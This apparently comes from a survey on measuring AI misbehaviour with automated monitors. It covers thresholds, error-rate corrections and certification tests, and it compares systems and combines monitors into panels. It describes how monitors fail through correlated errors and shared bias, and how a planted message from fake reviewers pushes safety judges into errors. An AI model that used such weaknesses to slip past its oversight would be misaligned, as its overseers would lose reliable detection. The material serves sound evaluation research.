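A threshold can fail even when the monitor is still as good at telling good from bad. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector of backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. The detector's scores for clean inputs shifted when the task changed from mathematics to summarising, but backdoored inputs still scored very differently from clean ones on average. Setting a new threshold for each kind of task would recover much of the performance.

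A wide safety margin can also keep error rates within target when the data changes. *CARE* (2026), a system that checks medical summaries for omissions, used cautious thresholds that kept errors well within its 15% target on familiar data. When the researchers moved these thresholds between datasets, 19 of 20 transfers stayed within the target, and the other reached 15.5%. But the formal guarantee no longer applied, and the thresholds no longer used reviewers' time efficiently. The researchers still recommend recalibrating for each new setting.

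### Estimating the true rate of misbehaviour

Even with a good threshold, the share of transcripts that a monitor flags is not the share that contain misbehaviour. Write q for the share flagged and, as before, b for the true rate of misbehaviour, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate. Then:

q = b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f

Solving for b gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests:

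b = (q − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

Suppose a monitor flags 10% of transcripts and catches 90% of misbehaviour. The corrected rate depends heavily on the false alarm rate:

| False alarm rate | Calculation | Estimated rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 ÷ 85 | 5.9% |
| 8% | 2 ÷ 82 | 2.4% |
| 10% | 0 ÷ 80 | 0% |

If the false alarm rate were 12%, the formula would give a negative number, which would mean that at least one input is wrong or chance has affected the sample.

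A sample of 100 labelled benign transcripts is too small to distinguish between these rows. If a monitor flags five of them, the 95% interval for its false alarm rate runs from about 2% to 11%. The corrected rate of misbehaviour could then be anything from about 9% down to zero, even if the other inputs were exact.

The correction can reconcile very different measured rates. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, the HarmBench classifier flagged 53% of responses and Qwen2.5-7B flagged 8%. Correcting each figure with that judge's own error rates gives 45%, which matches the human labels. This match is guaranteed because the error rates were measured on the same responses. On new data, an estimate based on Qwen2.5-7B would be much less reliable than one based on the HarmBench classifier. Qwen2.5-7B caught only 17% of harmful responses, so the formula divides by about 0.16, and an error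 of one percentage point in the false alarm rate would change the result by more than three points.

The formula also assumes that the monitor has the same error rates on the new transcripts as on the labelled ones. A change in the benign work can invalidate this assumption, just as it can invalidate a threshold. A corrected rate also doesn't identify which flagged transcripts are bad.

### Tests that allow for the monitor's errors

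Evaluators often need to know whether a system's rate of misbehavior is below a limit, such as 5% of cases. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that combines a few human labels with many verdicts from a language-model judge. The test assumes that the system's rate is at or above the limit and certifies the system only if the evidence against that assumption is strong enough. The aim is to wrongly certify such a system no more than, say, 5% of the time.

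The test first converts the limit into the share of transcripts that the judge would flag if the system were exactly at it. For a limit L, this is:

converted limit = f + (1 − m − f) × L

A judge with a 5% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate would flag 9.25% of cases if the true rate were exactly at the 5% limit. The share actually flagged must be below 9.25% by a margin that covers chance error in that share and in the estimates of the miss rate and the false alarm rate.

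Suppose people have labelled 500 transcripts, 25 of which contain misbehaviour, and the judge has read another 10,000. The formula from Feng and colleagues gives the following results for a limit of 5% and a miss rate of 10%. The last row uses the standard test for human labels alone.

| Evidence | Share flagged must be below | True rate with an even chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with 5% false alarms, error rates known exactly | 8.8% | 4.4% |
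| Judge with 5% false alarms, error rates estimated | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| Judge with 1% false alarms, error rates estimated | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| The 500 human labels alone | – | 3.4% |

Feng and colleagues call the difference between the first two rows the oracle gap, which arises from having to estimate the judge's error rates. In this example, uncertainty about the false alarm rate accounts for more than four-fifths of the total variance. Labelling more benign transcripts would therefore help much more than having the judge read a million transcripts instead of 10,000, which would only raise the cut-off from 7.5% to 7.6%.

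The judge with 5% false alarms is worse than no judge, because a system must be safer to pass with it than with the 500 human labels alone. The judge with 1% false alarms is an improvement. Feng and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which a judge helps. With numbers like these, the judge's false alarm rate has to be somewhat below the limit the system is trying to meet, which is hard to achieve when misbehaviour is rare.

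The researchers' theory agreed well with tests on datasets of abusive comments, hate speech and harmful chatbot replies. They acknowledge that a related method, prediction-powered inference, often detects safe systems more reliably. That method uses the judge's verdicts to make an estimate from human labels more precise, without modelling the judge's errors separately. Their own method has the advantage of showing whether misses or false alarms are causing the problem.

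If the judge raises no false alarms on the labelled cases, the formula sets the uncertainty about its false alarm rate to zero. But a judge with a true rate of almost 1% could still raise none on 300 benign cases. This error matters a great deal when the limit is also around 1%.

### Comparing two systems

Someone who only wants to know which of two systems misbehaves more might hope that the monitor's errors cancel out. They do not cancel, but they are fairly harmless if the monitor has the same error rates on both systems. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by 1 − m − f, so it shrinks and keeps its direction. If the error rates differ between the systems, the comparison can come out backwards:

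| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of misbehaviour | 10% | 5% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 10% |
| Caught misbehaviour, share of all transcripts | 9% | 4.5% |
| False alarms, share of all transcripts | 1.8% | 9.5% |
| Measured rate of misbehaviour | 10.8% | 14% |

A monitor can make system B look worse than system A even when A misbehaves twice as often. This could easily happen if B tends to discuss temptations at length before rejecting them, since monitors often flag such discussion. Liu and colleagues found that guard models' performance depended on which model had written the responses. Llama Guard 3's F1 score, for example, ranged from 60 on responses from Llama 2 to 91 on those from Starling. The scores may have differed partly because some models gave more harmful responses than others, since F1 depends on the base rate. Unequal error rates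 across models may also partly explain why Young's classifiers ranked the models differently.

Crayton (2026) shows in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* that a monitor overstates a system's rate of misbehaviour by f(1 − b) − mb, where f is the monitor's false-alarm rate, m is its miss rate and b is the system's true rate of misbehaviour. The measured difference between two systems is therefore wrong by the difference between their overstatements. A single accuracy figure for the monitor, pooled over both systems, cannot reveal this error.

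Crayton's own experiment compared prompts instead of systems. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and an automatic scorer checked whether they made unsupported claims. The scorer's pooled F1 score was 92, but its false alarm rate ranged from 3% with one prompt (one of 38 harmless responses) to 33% with another (seven of 21). These samples are small, and an overall test did not establish that the underlying rates differed.

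The more convincing evidence comes from 300 matched cases, in which the same models answered the same questions under different prompts. According to the automatic scorer, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral prompt. When a separate language model labelled the same responses, the increase was 2.3 points, and the 95% interval included zero. Two other comparisons kept their direction, and none reversed. Crayton had no human labels, so the scorer's errors are defined only by disagreement with the second model, though a third model's labels gave the same 2.3-point increase.

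Crayton also tried the Rogan–Gladen correction on one of the comparisons that had kept its direction. The difference was 11.3 points by the scorer's measurements and 7.0 by the second model's labels. Correcting each prompt's rate separately gave a difference of 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to 19.7. The interval was wide because only 48 labelled responses per prompt were available to estimate the error rates.

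It is usually better to label matched cases from both systems and calculate the difference directly from those labels. In Crayton's paired check, two models each labelled 300 cases under four prompts, for a total of 2,400 ratings. Estimating error rates well enough to compare them can take even more work. He roughly calculated that distinguishing a 20% false alarm rate from a 30% one would require about 292 benign responses for each prompt.

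## Combining several monitors

Human labels are expensive, so many teams give each transcript to several monitors and combine their answers. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter et al., 2024) compared a panel of smaller models from different families with a single large judge. Across six datasets, the panel did better, showed less bias towards particular models and cost less than a seventh as much. But a panel can correct a mistake only if most of its members don't make it, and later studies found that language models often make the same mistakes.

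### Rules for combining verdicts

| Rule | How it works |
|---|---|
| Any | Flag if at least one monitor does |
| Majority | Flag if more than half of the monitors do |
| All | Flag only if every monitor does |
| Average | Average the suspicion scores and apply one threshold |
| Weighted vote | Count the votes of more accurate monitors more heavily |
| Cascade | Let a second monitor check only what the first one flagged |

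Suppose three monitors each have a false alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 20%, and their errors are independent. A majority wrongly flags a benign transcript if exactly two monitors err (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%) or all three do (0.1³ = 0.1%), for a total of 2.8%. The same calculation gives a miss rate of 10.4%. The "any" rule misses only what all three miss (0.2³ = 0.8%), but it raises a false alarm unless all three are right (1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%).

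Now suppose that in half of the transcripts the three monitors share a single error draw, so they are all right or all wrong together. The majority's false alarm rate is then the average of 10% and 2.8%, or 6.4%.

| Rule | False alarms, independent errors | Misses, independent errors | False alarms, half shared | Misses, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 10.4% | 6.4% | 15.2% |
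| Any | 27.1% | 0.8% | 18.6% | 10.4% |
| All | 0.1% | 48.8% | 5.1% | 34.4% |

Majority voting still helps when the monitors share half their errors, but the "any" and "all" rules barely do. If the scores follow bell curves, a single monitor with its threshold lowered to give 18.6% false alarms would miss about 11% of misbehaviour, almost the same as "any" with three monitors. With its threshold raised to give 5.1% false alarms, it would miss about 31%, slightly less than "all" does.

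Averaging the monitors' scores takes into account how high each monitor's score was, which voting ignores. With bell-shaped scores and independent errors, averaging three monitors would raise d′ from 2.1 to 3.7. At the majority vote's false alarm rate of 2.8%, the average would miss only about 4% of misbehaviour. The scores have to be on comparable scales, or the monitor with the most extreme scores will have too much influence on the average.

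A weighted vote weights each verdict by how strong its evidence is. If m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate, a flag multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by (1 − m) ÷ f, which is 8 for these monitors, and a pass multiplies them by m ÷ (1 − f), or about 0.22. If 1% of transcripts contain misbehaviour, three flags raise the probability to 84% when the monitors' errors are independent, but to only 12% when the monitors share half their errors.

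These weights depend on error rates that a team may not know. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, estimates those rates without labels. It can start with the majority verdicts as provisional answers. It then estimates each monitor's error rates against those answers, reweights the votes to improve the answers, and repeats until the results settle. The method assumes that errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. If most of the monitors make the same mistake, it may treat that mistake as correct and give less weight to the monitor that was right.

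A cascade of two monitors gives the same verdicts as "all" but uses less compute. With two of the monitors above and a base rate of 1%, the second monitor would run on only about 11% of the transcripts. If their errors were independent, false alarms would fall to 1% and misses would rise to 36%. The first monitor in a cascade therefore needs a low threshold, and even then misses can rise, as they did in Anthropic's auto mode.

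### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from over 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice. When both were wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no connection between them.

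This measure does not transfer directly to monitors. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two monitors that are both wrong about a transcript always agree. The relevant measure for a panel is how often its members are wrong about the same transcripts.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that compares two models' agreement with the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. For yes-or-no questions, it can show whether the models err on the same cases more often than chance. Among 130 models, the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even across developers. The researchers warn that this similarity could weaken juries of models.

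They also found that judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. More similar models still tended to get higher marks after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They tested judgements of correctness, not misbehaviour, but a panel of monitors that all resemble the monitored model might be lenient in the same way.

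One way to express the overlap is as an effective number of votes. If k judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, then:

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

In the three-monitor example with half the errors shared, r is 0.5, so the three monitors count as 1.5 independent ones. As the number of monitors k grows, this effective number approaches 1 ÷ r, so at this correlation a hundred monitors would count as fewer than two.

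Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference answer was the most common one among 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

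People also disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kohli found only 2.0 effective votes on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers and the right choice is clearer. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used a larger panel of 32 models on the same kind of task as Kohli and still got only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes.

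Monitors built on models from different companies can still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench, although each model was 91% to 93% accurate. Wrong reference labels might explain part of this correlation. A judge that is 92% accurate makes about 32 errors on the test's 400 pairs, so a dozen wrong labels would make good judges' errors look strongly correlated.

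The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, which suggests combining strong and weak judges. Doing so had mixed results. On RewardBench, a panel of six leading and five small models was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a set of human preferences about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71% to 68%.

Li and colleagues got a smaller but more consistent gain by starting with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replacing one or two of the strongest with models ranked 15th or lower. Accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the strong models they removed had largely duplicated one another.

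More complex voting rules have recovered little of the accuracy lost when judges make the same errors. On Kohli's main dataset, majority voting was 72.0% accurate, weighting judges by their known accuracy gave 72.2%, and Dawid–Skene gave 70.7%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to use a small labelled sample to choose the best voting rule. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, it chose plain majority voting every time.

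The effective number of votes can be misleading. Hossain and colleagues simulated a failure in which several judges that favoured answers in a certain position were wrong together. As they made this failure more common, the panel's verdicts became less reliable, but its effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. A panel therefore needs to be tested directly for false alarms and misses.

### Panels that judge safety

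Hu and Qu (2026) ran such a test in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*. Six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each judged items from six safety datasets, and the panel flagged an item if at least four of them did. The average model wrongly flagged 36.4% of the benign items on its own, while the panel flagged 21.6%. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have flagged only 8.6%.

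The researchers then asked each model to judge the same items again after reading a message that appeared to come from six other reviewers. In one version of the message, all six reviewers abstained, and in another they all chose the wrong answer.

| Condition | False alarms, average model | False alarms, panel | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
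| Reviewers abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Reviewers choose the wrong answer | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

When the reviewers abstained, the panel also missed a smaller share of harmful items than its average member did (6.3% against 8.2%), so voting made the panel better at telling harmful items from safe ones, not merely stricter. The misleading message reversed the benefit. Alone, all six models had judged a question about gutting a fish to be safe, but after the message all six flagged it. When most members are more likely than not to err, a majority vote raises the error rate, even if their errors are otherwise independent.

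The message mostly caused false alarms. Models that disagreed with it switched to "unsafe" 75% of the time but to "safe" only 17% of the time, though these figures come from different mixtures of items and models. The effect varied widely among newer commercial models. Depending on the dataset, the message changed 8% to 20% of GPT-4.1-mini's correct verdicts on benign items and 12% to 58% of GPT-5.4-mini's. A panel whose members read one another's verdicts, or a shared summary, could have the same problem, and Hu and Qu suggest keeping the members' inputs separate.

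*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) provides evidence on the "any" rule from code review. Juries of one to six open models checked 492 database queries, and a jury accepted a query only if every member approved, which is the same as flagging a query if any member objects. The paper's "false positives" are wrong queries that a jury accepted, which would be misses for a monitor.

Some single models approved nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best pairs and trios still approved nearly all the correct queries, but less than about 60% of the wrong ones. Juries of four or five approved fewer wrong queries but rejected more correct ones, as expected under the "any" rule. Juries that included the weaker models also tended to do worse. Ullah and Serwadda recommend small unanimous juries, but their best small juries still had high miss rates.

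### Errors that voting cannot remove

Voting reduces errors that differ between monitors, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored other models' medical diagnoses, and the researchers averaged the three scores. This jury of models was consistently stricter than panels of human experts. Because the three models agreed closely with one another, the researchers could detect the bias only by comparing the jury's scores with 300 expert scores, which they then used to calibrate the jury.

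The same remedy works for a panel of monitors. A panel gives one verdict per transcript, so a team can measure the panel's false alarm rate and miss rate on labelled transcripts and use them in the test that Feng and colleagues designed for single judges. Multiplying the members' separate error rates would give far too optimistic a result.

Combining monitors also causes a problem when they define misbehaviour differently. Suppose one of three monitors counts skipping a slow test as cheating and the other two do not. An "any" rule flags whatever fits at least one definition, an "all" rule flags only what fits every definition, and majority voting flags what fits most of them. The combined definition may be one that nobody wrote down or would have chosen.

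This could have happened in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), which took its labels from a majority vote of seven safety judges. The judges included two guard models, several prompted models and a rubric that gives graded scores. A multi-judge version of kappa was only about 0.23 across the group, and one pair had a kappa of 0.03. The paper relies on the vote to average out each judge's biases. This can work if the biases point in different directions, but if the judges are applying different policies, the vote merely reflects the policy that the most judges apply. Giving every monitor the same detailed definition before the vote is a better start, since clearer rules made most of Beno's monitors more accurate and more alike.

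### Using disagreement as a signal

A split vote can be useful even when the majority verdict is not, because it suggests which transcripts a person should read. This is what would happen if the three monitors from the earlier example read 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contained misbehaviour:

| Monitors that flag | Misbehaving, independent errors | Benign, independent errors | Misbehaving, half shared | Benign, half shared |
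|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 51 | 10 | 66 | 500 |
| Two | 38 | 267 | 19 | 134 |
| One | 10 | 2,406 | 5 | 1,203 |
| None | 1 | 7,217 | 10 | 8,064 |

If the monitors make independent errors, a team could act on the 61 unanimous flags and have someone read the 305 transcripts with two flags. The team would find 89 of the 100 bad cases. Reading the 2,416 transcripts with one flag as well would find only ten more.

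When monitors make the same errors, fewer of the mistakes show up in split votes and more in unanimous ones. The team would then have 566 unanimous flags, 500 of them false alarms, and no monitor would flag ten of the bad cases. Reviewing only the split votes would miss both problems, so reviewers also need to read a sample of the unanimous verdicts.

Kohli's nine judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items. Their majority verdict was right on 63% of these, compared with 91% of the unanimous items. Reviewing every split item would have covered about 90% of the panel's errors, but a person would have had to read more than two-thirds of the data. The 9% error rate on unanimous items is far above the rate of about 0.02% expected if the judges' errors had been independent.

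*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three judges that decided whether a model had refused a harmful request. An outside judge checked the majority verdicts and disagreed mainly where the three had split. Split votes are therefore a reasonable place to look for errors, although the outside judge was also a language model and could make the same mistakes as the other three.

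Some researchers discard the disputed cases instead. *Do Encoders Suffice?* kept a response only if none of its seven judges, or at least five of them, called it harmful. This probably gives cleaner labels, but it also removes the borderline cases on which monitors most need testing, so a monitor's error rates are likely to be lower than in ordinary use. Disputed cases can also be useful for training, as in the MoME experiment, if something other than the two monitors determines which one was right.

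Researchers measuring how often models misbehave can report each monitor's results separately. Young, whose pipeline included a vote of three models, recommends giving a range across several classifiers. In his data, the range for acknowledged hints would be 70% to 83%. A range lets readers see which conclusions depend on the choice of monitor. But the true rate can lie outside the range if all the monitors share a bias, so it is not a confidence interval.

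### One stronger monitor instead

Three equally expensive monitors cost three times as much to run as one, so it makes sense to compare them with a single monitor that costs as much as all three. With bell-shaped scores, the single monitor would need a d′ of about 3.2 to match the majority vote of three independent monitors that each have a d′ of 2.1. If the three share half their errors, it would need a d′ of about 2.5.

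In Kohli's tests, the best single judge did about as well as the panel of nine on one dataset and beat it on the other three by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues also found that strong single judges did better. On RewardBench, GPT, Claude and Grok were 92% accurate on average, while a majority vote of five small open models was 70.5% accurate. On the safety preferences, the gap was much smaller, at 71% to 69%. Verga and colleagues' finding that small models could outvote a large one therefore does not hold for every task and generation of models, though a panel of small models may still be cheaper.

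In a cascade, a cheap monitor with a low threshold reads everything, and a strong one reads only what the first flags. This can provide some of the strong monitor's accuracy at a lower price.

A team without labelled transcripts also cannot know which single monitor is best. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate judge in Kohli's main test, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate on another dataset. Voting gives some protection against choosing a poor monitor. In the main test, the panel was 72% accurate, while its weakest member was 64% accurate.
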